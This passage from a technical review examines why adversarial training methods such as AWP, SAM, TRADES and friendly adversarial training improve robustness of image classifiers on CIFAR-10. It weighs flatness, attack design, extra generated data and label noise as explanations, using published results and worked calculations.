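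A more direct experiment varied which images determine the weight shift. When Yu and colleagues chose the shift to raise the loss only on adversarial images that already had a low loss, robust overfitting disappeared. When they used only high-loss images, the network still overfitted and became less robust. These results fit poorly with a general flatness explanation. If flatness of the whole surface were what mattered, we would expect shifts based on high-loss images to help too, because those images contribute more to the robust loss than low-loss ones do.

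This finding led to robust weight perturbation, a method that shifts the weights to raise the loss only on images whose loss is below a threshold, which is 1.7 for CIFAR-10. A cross-entropy of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-1.7}\approx18\%$ for the correct class, so the images below the threshold may include some that the network misclassifies.

On a Wide ResNet trained with standard AT, robust weight perturbation beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.8 under CW. As with MART, much of the PGD advantage probably arises because cross-entropy gradients guide the attack poorly. With TRADES, the method's lead was larger under CW (2.15 points) than under PGD-20 (1.25 points), so the problem doesn't arise with every training method.

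In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), the same group, Yu, Han and colleagues, tested the role of low-loss images without any weight shifts. They removed from training the images whose loss fell in a chosen range. Removing low-loss images from the start eliminated robust overfitting, but removing high-loss images shortly before overfitting began did not.

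Discarding low-loss images wastes data, so two other methods keep them. Loss scaling scales the loss of each one up to 1.5. For an image with a loss of 0.1, this makes the gradient 15 times as large, and the oversized steps keep the network from fitting closely. The second method shifts the weights to raise the loss on low-loss images. The table gives robust accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

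| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight shifts for low-loss images | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Weight shifts and loss scaling both almost eliminated the decline late in training, but only weight shifts raised robustness under AutoAttack. The network trained with loss scaling looked robust to PGD but was much less robust than one trained with standard AT. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network's sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits.

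The result supports the idea that low-loss images cause robust overfitting, but it also shows that preventing overfitting isn't enough to produce AWP's gains. Perturbing the weights must therefore either have another benefit or avoid some harm that loss scaling causes. Flatness could be that benefit, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because multiplying gradients by 15 changes training in many ways.

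Weight shifts measurably reduce how closely the network fits its training images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports the losses of a ResNet-18 trained with weight shifts for low-loss images. At the end of training, 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5 (a probability above 0.61 for the correct class), compared with over 40% under standard AT. The average probability of the correct class was about 0.4, compared with at least 0.5 under standard AT.

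Methods like AWP change confidence and fit as well as flatness, so even when they improve robustness, it is unclear which change is responsible.

### Averaging the weights

Another common way to look for flat regions is to average a network's weights over the course of training and use the average as the final network. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points by adding averaging to standard AT, slightly more than the 1.11 points they gained by switching to TRADES. Averaging changes neither the attack nor the training loss, so a gain as large as that of TRADES doesn't require a new objective.

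The gain from averaging weights may not come from flatness. Training with small batches makes the weights fluctuate around a minimum, and their average lies closer to it. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12aw^2$ and the weight fluctuates around zero with standard deviation $s$. The expected loss is then $\tfrac12as^2$, and averaging $k$ independent positions reduces it to $\tfrac12as^2/k$. With $a=20$, $s=0.1$ and $k=10$, the expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01, although the curvature is 20 everywhere.

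Averaging reduces noise, but on a real loss surface it may also move the network to a flatter region. Researchers would have to separate these two effects to attribute the improvement to flatness.

### Flattening the surface without adversarial images

AWP combines weight shifts with attacks on the images. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) uses only the weight shifts. It minimises the highest loss on clean images within a radius $r$ of the current weights:

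$$\min_w\max_{\|v\|\le r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i),y_i\big).$$

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ten-step PGD, using perturbation budgets much smaller than the usual 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
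|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, largest radius | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| AT with budget 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| AT with budget 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

SAM made the network more robust without lowering clean accuracy, but its robustness gain over ordinary training shrank from 16.5 to 6.7 points when the perturbation budget doubled. Standard adversarial training with the smallest budget was far more robust than SAM and lost only 0.9 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. Wei, Zhu and Zhang recommend SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy and low compute use matter most, but SAM trails it by 25 to 63 points even at an eighth to a quarter of the usual perturbation budget.

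Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In the follow-up paper *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack with a small Euclidean budget of 32/255. Robust accuracy was 31.7% for ordinary training, 51.8% for SAM, 79.5% for adversarial training and 80.1% for adversarial weight perturbation. The exact SAM figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8% for what appears to be the same smaller radius. The optimiser also matters a great deal, since ordinary training with Adam reached only 13.9%.

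Both studies explain the benefit with the same simplified model. One feature matches the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability $p$, and a small attack can't change it. Each of $d$ other features carries a little information, with mean $\eta$ times the label and variance 1, and an attack can shift all of them. A linear classifier gives these weak features a weight of 1 and the reliable feature a weight of $a$, so a larger $a$ makes it more robust. The best weight in ordinary training is

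$$a^*=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with budget $\epsilon<\eta$ multiplies this by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. According to both papers, SAM multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac23r^2$. The derivation contains an error, however, because it replaces the factor $e^{-a^2/(2d)}$ from the Gaussian density with $e^{-a^2}$. With the correct factor, the result for small $r$ is

$$a_{\mathrm{SAM}}\approx a^*\Big(1+\frac{r^2}{3d}\Big).$$

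With $p=0.9$, $\eta=0.1$ and $d=100$, the weight $a^*$ is approximately 11.0. Adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.05$ doubles it to 22.0, while SAM with $r=1$ raises it only to 11.02. The published formula gives 18.3 for the same SAM setting. SAM still favours the reliable feature in the model, but the effect is too small to account for the improvements on CIFAR-10.

The SAM experiments test whether shifting weights can replace adversarial images in training. They don't test the claim about TRADES and MART, that flatness narrows the gap between training and test robustness when a network trains on adversarial images.

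### Better networks with sharper minima

Sharpness-aware training doesn't always produce flatter networks. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order, and repeated each comparison ten times. They measured sharpness in several ways, including two that don't change when a network's layers are rescaled.

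SAM raised a ResNet-18's ordinary test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.0% to 79.4%, and its accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise and compression, from 58.6% to 66.3%. But the minimum was sharper by both rescaling-resistant measures. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.032 to 0.107, and relative flatness, which despite its name is higher for sharper minima, rose from 34.6 to 75.1. In two-dimensional plots of the loss, the minimum often looked broader with regularisation even when these measures increased.

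The pattern has exceptions. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM alone slightly reduced both sharpness measures that the team could calculate. Adding SAM to data augmentation on CIFAR-10 lowered one sharpness measure and raised the other two.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharper minima can reflect a more complex function the network has to learn. Differences in confidence are another possible explanation. SAM reduced the network's calibration error from 0.186 to 0.108, so the network trained without it was probably more overconfident. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as predictions approach certainty, so an overconfident network could look flat on its training images.

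The SAM results show that training against harmful weight shifts can improve generalisation without making the final network flatter by standard measures. AWP's success therefore can't by itself establish that flatness causes robust generalisation. However, the SAM results don't show that AWP makes networks sharper. The SAM experiments included no adversarial attacks, and Stutz and colleagues found that AWP improves worst-case flatness on adversarial test images.

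## Whether the gains come from the attack used in training

AWP changes how closely a network fits its training images as well as how flat its loss surface is, so flatness is not the only possible explanation for its success. The attack used in training could also affect generalisation, because it determines which images the network trains on. TRADES uses a different attack from standard AT and might generalise better because that attack generates more useful examples.

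Researchers can change several parts of an attack separately: the loss it maximises, its starting point, the number of steps, the radius (the perturbation budget in training), the stopping rule, and the batch normalisation mode. Batch normalisation uses the current batch's mean and variance in training mode, and stored averages in evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues found that the TRADES code generates its examples in evaluation mode, whereas Rice and colleagues used training mode for AT.

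TRADES and AT therefore differ in the attack's loss, its starting noise and the normalisation mode. The number of steps, the radius and early stopping can't explain TRADES's lead, because both methods usually take ten steps with a radius of about 8/255 and don't stop early. Experiments that vary these three settings still show how much changing the attack can achieve.

### The case for the attack

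Standard adversarial training resembles a zero-sum game, because the attack maximises the same loss that training minimises. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Cross-entropy is only a substitute for the number of errors, though a reasonable one for training, because a low enough cross-entropy rules out errors. But an attack that raises cross-entropy needn't cause an error, and Robey and colleagues show that the usual substitution leaves no guarantee of the trained network's robustness.

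Suppose class 1 is correct and the attack can change the network's probabilities to either $(0.40,0.30,0.30)$ or $(0.48,0.51,0.01)$. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The standard attack maximises cross-entropy, so it produces the first case, which the network still classifies correctly, and misses the second, which is an adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues instead use an attack that maximises the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's, but train the model to minimise a different loss. They report robustness comparable to standard methods and no robust overfitting. In the later thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey argues that earlier work on robust overfitting mostly proposed heuristics and never traced the problem to a fundamental limitation of adversarial training.

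If they are right, the choice of attack explains why AT loses robustness late in training. But their argument doesn't explain why TRADES beats AT, because TRADES is also a zero-sum game. Its cross-entropy term depends only on the clean image, so the perturbation that maximises the KL term also maximises the whole training loss.

Other researchers attribute the gains to stronger attacks more generally. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, expected that solving the inner maximisation more thoroughly would give a better defence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes methods with the same aim, including LAS-AT, which adjusts the attack's strength for each image, and CFA, which adjusts it for each class.

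### Combining each attack with each training loss

To separate the effect of the attack from that of the training loss, Gowal and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with the AT and TRADES losses, pairing each loss with each of three attacks. One attack maximised cross-entropy, another the KL divergence, and the third the margin, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. The table gives robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin and under their stronger combination of attacks.

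| Training loss | Attack loss | PGD-40 | Strong attacks | PGD-40, extra images | Strong attacks, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 61.46% | 58.41% |
| AT | KL | 50.67% | 48.53% | 59.49% | 56.89% |
| AT | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 61.53% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 61.25% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85% | 51.91% | 61.11% | 59.45% |
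| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 61.37% | 57.82% |

Ordinary TRADES, which trains with the KL attack, is 1.11 points more accurate than ordinary AT under strong attacks. Switching AT to the TRADES loss alone adds 1.96 points, and then switching to the KL attack as well removes 0.85. Switching the attack first lowers accuracy by 2.27 points, and then switching the loss raises it by 3.38.

| Data and order of changes | Effect of training loss | Effect of attack | Total |
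|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training loss first | +1.96 | −0.85 | +1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, attack first | +3.38 | −2.27 | +1.11 |
| Extra images, training loss first | +0.57 | +0.47 | +1.04 |
| Extra images, attack first | +2.56 | −1.52 | +1.04 |

Neither order is more correct. Averaged over both orders, the training loss adds 2.7 points and the attack subtracts 1.6 on CIFAR-10 alone. With extra images, the training loss adds 1.6 points and the attack subtracts 0.5. The training loss helps in every row, but the KL attack helps in only one.

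That one positive effect, 0.47 points, could easily be chance. AT's score has a standard deviation between runs of about 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 with extra images. If the other combinations vary as much, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 with extra images. The 0.47-point gain is only 1.3 standard deviations, while the 0.85-point loss on CIFAR-10 is 2.6. The 1.96-point effect of the training loss is far larger than the variation between runs. The corresponding effect with extra images, 0.57 points, is less certain, partly because Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two networks for each combination other than ordinary AT.

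The order matters because the KL attack hurts AT much more than it hurts TRADES. On a misclassified image, the KL attack can push the prediction towards the correct class, so AT trains on an easier example. The clean accuracies fit this explanation. AT reached 88.21% with the KL attack and 84.85% with cross-entropy, and we would expect a weaker attack to give higher clean accuracy. The TRADES loss, by contrast, penalises the same changes in the prediction that the KL attack maximises.

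Li and colleagues suggest that, in the unstable runs where TRADES masks gradients, the network may overfit to the particular perturbations that the KL attack produces. MART also gained nothing from this attack.

### Why the margin attack fails here

Training with the margin attack makes AT look better under PGD-40 but worse under strong attacks. This combination had the highest PGD-40 score of the six, both with and without extra images. Under strong attacks, its score fell by about six points, compared with about three for ordinary AT, and with extra images it finished last. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which was milder when they used the TRADES training loss.

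These results also bear on Robey and colleagues' proposal to use different losses for the attack and the training. Four of the six combinations do this, giving eight comparisons with the ordinary version of the same method across the two data settings. Robust accuracy was lower with different losses in seven of the eight, so using different losses is not enough by itself to improve it. But Robey and colleagues' attack targets each wrong class separately, so the failure of Gowal and colleagues' margin attack doesn't show that theirs would fail too.

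### Starting noise and batch normalisation

The smaller starting noise in TRADES probably doesn't explain its lead either. Gowal and colleagues describe only one starting rule for PGD, a random point within the budget, and TRADES still led AT in their experiments. None of these studies varies only the starting noise in ten-step training, so the noise could still have a small effect.

The evidence on batch normalisation is more direct. Pang and colleagues trained six architectures with AT, generating the adversarial examples with batch normalisation in either training or evaluation mode. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by −0.34 to +0.24 points. For TRADES, the effect on robust accuracy ranged from −0.59 to +1.13 points. The largest increase came from a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with a radius of 0.031. With a nearly identical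 radius of 8/255 (about 0.0314), evaluation mode lowered the same architecture's robust accuracy by 0.03 points, so most of that increase was probably chance.

With the higher weight decay, TRADES led AT on this architecture by 1.64 points when both used training mode and by 1.87 when both used evaluation mode. The normalisation mode therefore doesn't account for TRADES's advantage.

### The number and size of the steps

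The number of attack steps can have a much larger effect, at least when it falls to one. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) compared one-step and multi-step training on a ResNet-18 in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AT, multi-step | 82.36% | 51.14% |
| AT, one step | 84.79% | 46.30% |
| TRADES, multi-step | 82.33% | 52.74% |
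| TRADES, one step | 83.39% | 46.98% |

Using a one-step attack lowered AT's score by 4.8 points and TRADES's by 5.8, so TRADES's lead shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7. TRADES's advantage may depend on a reasonably thorough attack. But the smaller lead is hard to interpret because the one-step AT score is the best of ten runs, and many of those runs failed, which brought their average down to 42.11%.

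One-step training also depends heavily on the starting point. Chen and colleagues found that without a random start, the loss was lower after the attack than before it. The attack has to cover almost the whole budget in one step, which can overshoot the maximum on a curved surface. They argue that random starting noise effectively replaces the loss with its average over nearby points. The average is smoother, so a long step is less likely to overshoot.

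Making the training attack more thorough seems to bring little benefit beyond a moderate number of steps. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to gradient masking, but that using more than ten didn't significantly improve their results.

Training with a one-step attack can also work much better if it keeps the loss nearly linear around each image. In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) penalised the difference between the loss after the attack and a linear prediction of it. They also kept the training loss from falling too low. With both changes, their network reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.4% for ten-step TRADES and 43.4% for seven-step AT. The number of steps an attack needs therefore depends on how curved the loss is around the images.

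In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that always using the same step size can lead a network to resist only particular perturbation sizes. They call this epsilon overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step perturbations of 8/255 withstood one-step perturbations of 6/255 but was vulnerable to smaller ones of 2/255.

The SORA method draws a random step size for each pixel value. It lowers the maximum step size when the loss gradient on the attacked image no longer aligns with the gradient at the starting point, which is a sign of curvature. SORA prevented catastrophic overfitting in the experiments, which shows that the attack's design can be decisive. The result doesn't explain the difference between AT and TRADES, because catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from the robust overfitting of multi-step AT.

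### Training with a larger radius

The best evidence for the attack explanation comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained standard AT with perturbations larger than 8/255 but still tested it at 8/255. TRADES doesn't make this change.

| Method and training radius | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, extra images |
|---|---|---|
| AT, 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| AT, 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| AT, 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |
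| TRADES, 8/255 | 51.91% | 59.45% |

When training uses only CIFAR-10, AT trails TRADES by 1.11 points, and increasing AT's attack radius to 9.6/255 closes 1.01 points of that gap. Changing the attack can therefore produce almost the same gain as TRADES without changing the form of the training loss. With extra images, the gap is 1.04 points and the larger radius closes only 0.36, about a third, and even that could be mostly variation between runs.

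Switching to TRADES and training AT with a larger radius could produce equal gains for different reasons. TRADES trains at 8/255, so it doesn't benefit directly from larger perturbations. Both changes could still work by trading some clean accuracy for robustness. Gowal and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why TRADES, which already controls that trade-off through $\beta$, didn't improve similarly with a larger radius. AT's clean accuracy was 83.60% at 9.6/255 and 84.85% at 8/255, but the latter figure varies by 1.2 points between runs, so the difference is too small to settle the question.

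### Attacks made deliberately weaker

A different proposal is that the standard attack is too strong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, introduced friendly adversarial training. If some perturbation makes the network confidently wrong, their method looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\min_{k}\ell(f_w(x+\delta),k)\ge\rho.$$

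The constraint requires the network's score for some wrong class $k$ to exceed its score for the correct class $y$ by at least $\rho$. If the attack can't cause an error, the method uses the perturbation with the highest loss, as in standard AT.

In practice, they approximate this by stopping PGD $\tau$ steps after the first misclassification. If the network first misclassifies the example after step 4 and $\tau=1$, the attack stops after step 5. As the network becomes more robust, the attack takes more steps to cause a misclassification, so the training examples gradually get harder.

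Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks can push images of one class so far across the decision boundary that they land among images of another, which makes both classes hard to learn. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, features from the two classes overlapped heavily after a 20-step attack but were much better separated when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

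They also prove an upper bound on robust error that is tighter than the one for an attack that always maximises the loss. But a tighter bound on one network's error doesn't imply that training with the weaker attack produces a more robust network.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 with three schedules that increased $\tau$ during training. Clean accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.0 points, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point. Robust accuracy fell further under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to between 45.96% and 46.60%.

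Part of the reason may be that images the network already misclassifies receive no perturbation when $\tau=0$. In the experiments that motivated MART, leaving such images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness.

Training can also start with a weaker attack. Pang and colleagues raised the attack radius from zero over the first 10 to 20 epochs, but this changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. The attack's strength seems to matter more late in training, when robust overfitting begins.

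### Robust overfitting as an imbalance

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, explain robust overfitting as a contest between the attack and the training algorithm. With a high learning rate, the network can't memorise the fine patterns that the attack adds to images, so robustness stays roughly constant. Cutting the learning rate lets the network fit those patterns, which breaks the balance between the attack and the training algorithm.

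To see how this could reduce test robustness, suppose that the attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training photograph of a dog. Before the cut, the network classifies the image as a cat. After the cut, it memorises the correct label and so learns to associate the faint cat pattern with dogs. An attack on a test photograph of a cat can then exploit a cat pattern to make the network classify the photograph as a dog.

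Wang, Li and colleagues tested several predictions of this account on CIFAR-10. They collected adversarial training images that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Those checkpoints classified most of the images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. Also as predicted, the more often the network had mistaken training images of one class for another before the cut, the more likely it became to make the opposite mistake on test images afterwards. Without a cut, this correlation was almost absent.

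The reversed mistakes are good evidence for the memorisation mechanism, because a general preference for flat minima wouldn't predict them. But these experiments changed the learning rate while keeping the attack fixed, so they show that training can become too strong for a given attack, not that the attack was badly designed.

The account also predicts that a very strong attack will restore the balance. When Wang, Li and colleagues varied the radius from 0 to 20/255, overfitting worsened up to about 10/255 and then lessened. Wei and colleagues saw only the increase, because their largest radius was 8/255.

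In another experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues increased the training attack's radius and number of steps only after the learning rate fell. They tested a running average of the network's weights at the usual radius of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy at the best checkpoint and robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Radius after the cut | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
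|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 10/255 | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% |
| 12/255 | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% |
| 14/255 | 73.92% | 50.28% | 48.53% |
| 16/255 | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% |

Doubling the attack radius reduced the loss of robustness late in training from 6.1 points to 1.1. The best checkpoint's robustness improved by at most 1.1 points, and clean accuracy fell by 14 points. Attack strength therefore affects robust overfitting much more than it affects peak robustness.

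Changing the training algorithm worked even better. When Wang, Li and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 1.5 instead of 10 and left the attack unchanged, robust accuracy was 50.81% at the best checkpoint and 50.58% at the end of training. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint was 81.90%. Robust overfitting can therefore almost disappear without any change to the attack, which fits the idea of an imbalance but not the stronger claim that the attack alone causes the overfitting.

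The TRADES attack also doesn't reliably protect against overfitting. In their comparison on a PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES lost 1.7 points between the best checkpoint and the end of training, while AT lost 5.2. But on a Wide ResNet-34-10, TRADES lost 7.1 points and AT lost 6.1. On this larger network, TRADES led AT by 0.8 points at the best checkpoint and trailed it by 0.3 at the end. Its resistance to overfitting must therefore depend on more than the attack.

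### Whether the attack could work through flatness

The attack and flatness explanations can both be true. Researchers choose the attack, and flatness is a property of the network that training produces, so a different attack could lead to a flatter network, which might then generalise better. The explanations conflict only if changing the attack improves robustness without making the network flatter.

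Wang, Li and colleagues combined the two ideas because they see flatness as limiting how closely the network fits difficult patterns. They added a penalty to AT that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a second copy with averaged weights. In their plots, both copies had flatter loss surfaces than with ordinary AT, and robust overfitting was much weaker.

ReBAT combines the penalty with a smaller cut in the learning rate. On the smaller network, it scored 51.13% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 51.22% at the end of training. Adding a stronger attack after the cut raised these figures only to 51.49% and 51.39%, while clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 81.86% to 78.71%.

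The stronger attack had helped more without the penalty and with the usual learning-rate cut. It may therefore address the same problem as the other two changes, leaving little to gain once those are made. The comparison isn't exact, because the version with the stronger attack also used a slightly larger learning-rate cut. It also doesn't separate the effect of flatness from the effect of a closer or looser fit.

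Stutz and colleagues measured flatness after increasing the attack radius used in AT from 8/255 to 9/255. They compared the networks at the end of training. Lower flatness values mean a flatter surface.

| Method | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Robust error, end | Robust error, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 8/255 | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| AT, 9/255 | 1.33 | 5.84 | 60.9% | 53.8% |
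| TRADES, 8/255 | 0.57 | 2.25 | 56.7% | 53.4% |

The larger radius reduced robust error by 1.9 points at the end of training. Average-case flatness got slightly worse and worst-case flatness slightly better. The worst-case change was smaller than the difference Stutz and colleagues saw when they retrained the AT baseline, so neither measure shows that the larger radius clearly flattened the surface. TRADES was much flatter by both measures. A larger radius can bring AT close to TRADES in early-stopped robustness without making the fully trained network nearly as flat.

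That is evidence against the idea that stronger attacks work through flatness, but it is weak because the early-stopped errors differ by only a few images and the flatness values come from the end of training. Yamada and colleagues' finding that larger radii sharpen the loss surface is also evidence against it, although they didn't test those networks at a common radius.

Changes to the learning rate can alter flatness even when the attack stays the same. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, cutting the learning rate later improved average-case flatness at the end of training from 1.21 to 0.80 and reduced robust error from 62.8% to 59.8%. The later cuts reduced overfitting but didn't improve the best network, since robust error with early stopping was 57.8%, compared with 54.6% for the usual schedule.

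Li and Yu describe TRADES, MART and robust self-training as methods that implicitly flatten the loss surface, but they measured how nearly linear the loss is as the image changes, not flatness in weight space. The loss stayed almost linear throughout multi-step TRADES training but became strongly curved when one-step AT failed. These two methods differ in both the number of steps and the training loss.

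Measuring the flatness of the networks from Gowal and colleagues' six combinations would be a better test, but they didn't do this. If TRADES trained on cross-entropy examples had as flat a loss surface as ordinary TRADES, the flatness would come mainly from the training loss. If AT trained on KL examples had a flatter surface than ordinary AT, its lower robust accuracy would be direct evidence that a flatter surface isn't enough to improve robustness.

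## Extra data, soft targets and weaker fitting as explanations

The flatness and attack accounts both leave out some of the most obvious differences between these methods and standard AT. Robust self-training uses eleven times as many images. TRADES trains the adversarial prediction towards the clean one, which is a softer target than a one-hot label. All three methods also produce networks that make more errors on their training images. Any of these differences could improve test robustness directly.

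### How many extra images, and which ones

The largest gain comes from extra data. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, extra images added 7.6 points to standard AT, and switching to the TRADES objective then added only 1.04. The runs with extra images also differed in batch size and training length, but another experiment suggests that these differences mattered little. As Gowal and colleagues increased the share of each batch that came from the original CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy gradually fell to the level of networks trained without extra images. If batch size and training length stayed the same in that experiment, the images themselves must account for most of the gain.

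They also varied the number of extra images. Like Carmon and colleagues, they selected the images with a classifier, keeping the highest-scoring ones for each class, so a larger set includes images that resemble CIFAR-10 less.

| Extra images | Robust accuracy, standard AT |
|---|---|
| None | 50.80% |
| 200,000 | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 59.12% |
| 500,000, as selected by Carmon and colleagues | 58.41% |
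| 1,000,000 | 58.89% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 200,000 images. Doubling the set from 500,000 to a million lowered the score by 0.23 points, which is within the variation between runs. The two sets of 500,000 came from the same procedure with different classifiers, yet their scores differ by 0.71 points, about two thirds of what TRADES added.

### Why robustness needs more data than accuracy

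In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues (2018), robustness can require 1,000 times as many training images as accuracy does. To see why, suppose an image has a million features, each equal to the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 32. The averaging rule multiplies each training image by its label and uses the average as the classifier's weights.

With one training image, each weight is 1 plus an error of about 32. The score of a clean test image then averages one million in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about one million, so the classifier is right about 84% of the time. An attack with $\epsilon=0.5$ shifts every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by

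$$\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|\approx0.5\times25\text{ million}\approx12.6\text{ million},$$

so the attack practically always succeeds.

With 1,000 training images, the error in each weight shrinks to about 1. The attack now lowers the score by only 0.58 million, to an average of 0.42 million with a standard deviation of 0.045 million, so it almost never succeeds. The errors in the weights largely cancel on a clean image, but an attack can exploit all of them at once. More data helps in this model because it makes the weights more accurate, and the explanation doesn't involve flatness.

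### Generated images and the best current results

Researchers have since turned to image generators for extra data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss is equivalent to

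$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{b}}{D^{c}}+E\,(1+F)^{s},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images, $F$ the FID, and the other letters are fitted constants. Poor images can hurt in two ways. They can increase the part of the loss that more images would reduce, and they can raise the loss that remains with unlimited images and weights.

Image quality also affects how best to use computing power. With ten times as much computing power, the optimal number of images grew by a factor of about 1.9 for the worst images (an FID of 35.5) and 2.7 for much better ones (an FID of 1.76).

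Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million generated images, and it reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their formulas predict a plateau near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy. All 98 models in that category date from 2018 to 2024. The top model is a Wide ResNet-94-16 that uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network's features after training instead of changing the training objective. *MeanSparse* raised this model's accuracy under PGD-50 from 76.36% to 78.21%.

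The underlying network is probably the one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. If so, it was trained with the TRADES loss ($\beta=5$), label smoothing and weight averaging. This doesn't show that TRADES is responsible for the record, because their scaling experiments all used this loss and included no comparison with standard AT.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a network trained without adversarial examples. The network's predictions are partly random, so the test used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaged over 20 random passes. The result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, but it suggests that high robustness may not require adversarial training.

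### Why one-hot labels may be wrong for attacked images

Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label is often partly wrong, because the attack changes what the image resembles. If attacked dog photographs should have a 90% probability of "dog", labelling them all as dogs with certainty amounts to mislabelling about 10% of them, and a network that memorises these labels learns the errors too.

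They also prove a lower bound on this label noise. The bound grows with the size of the perturbation for small budgets, and shrinks when the clean images are less ambiguous. But the proof requires the probability of the correct class to curve upwards in every direction around an image. This can't be true at an image where that probability peaks, so the experiments are better evidence.

Dong, Liu and Shang used an already robust classifier to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, then trained a new network on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. With a budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. Training on the original images caused no overfitting, and neither did adding Gaussian noise, even with a radius of 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that keeps adapting to the network, although the kind of perturbation matters. This result fits Wang, Li and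 colleagues' account, in which the network memorises misleading patterns that the attack adds.

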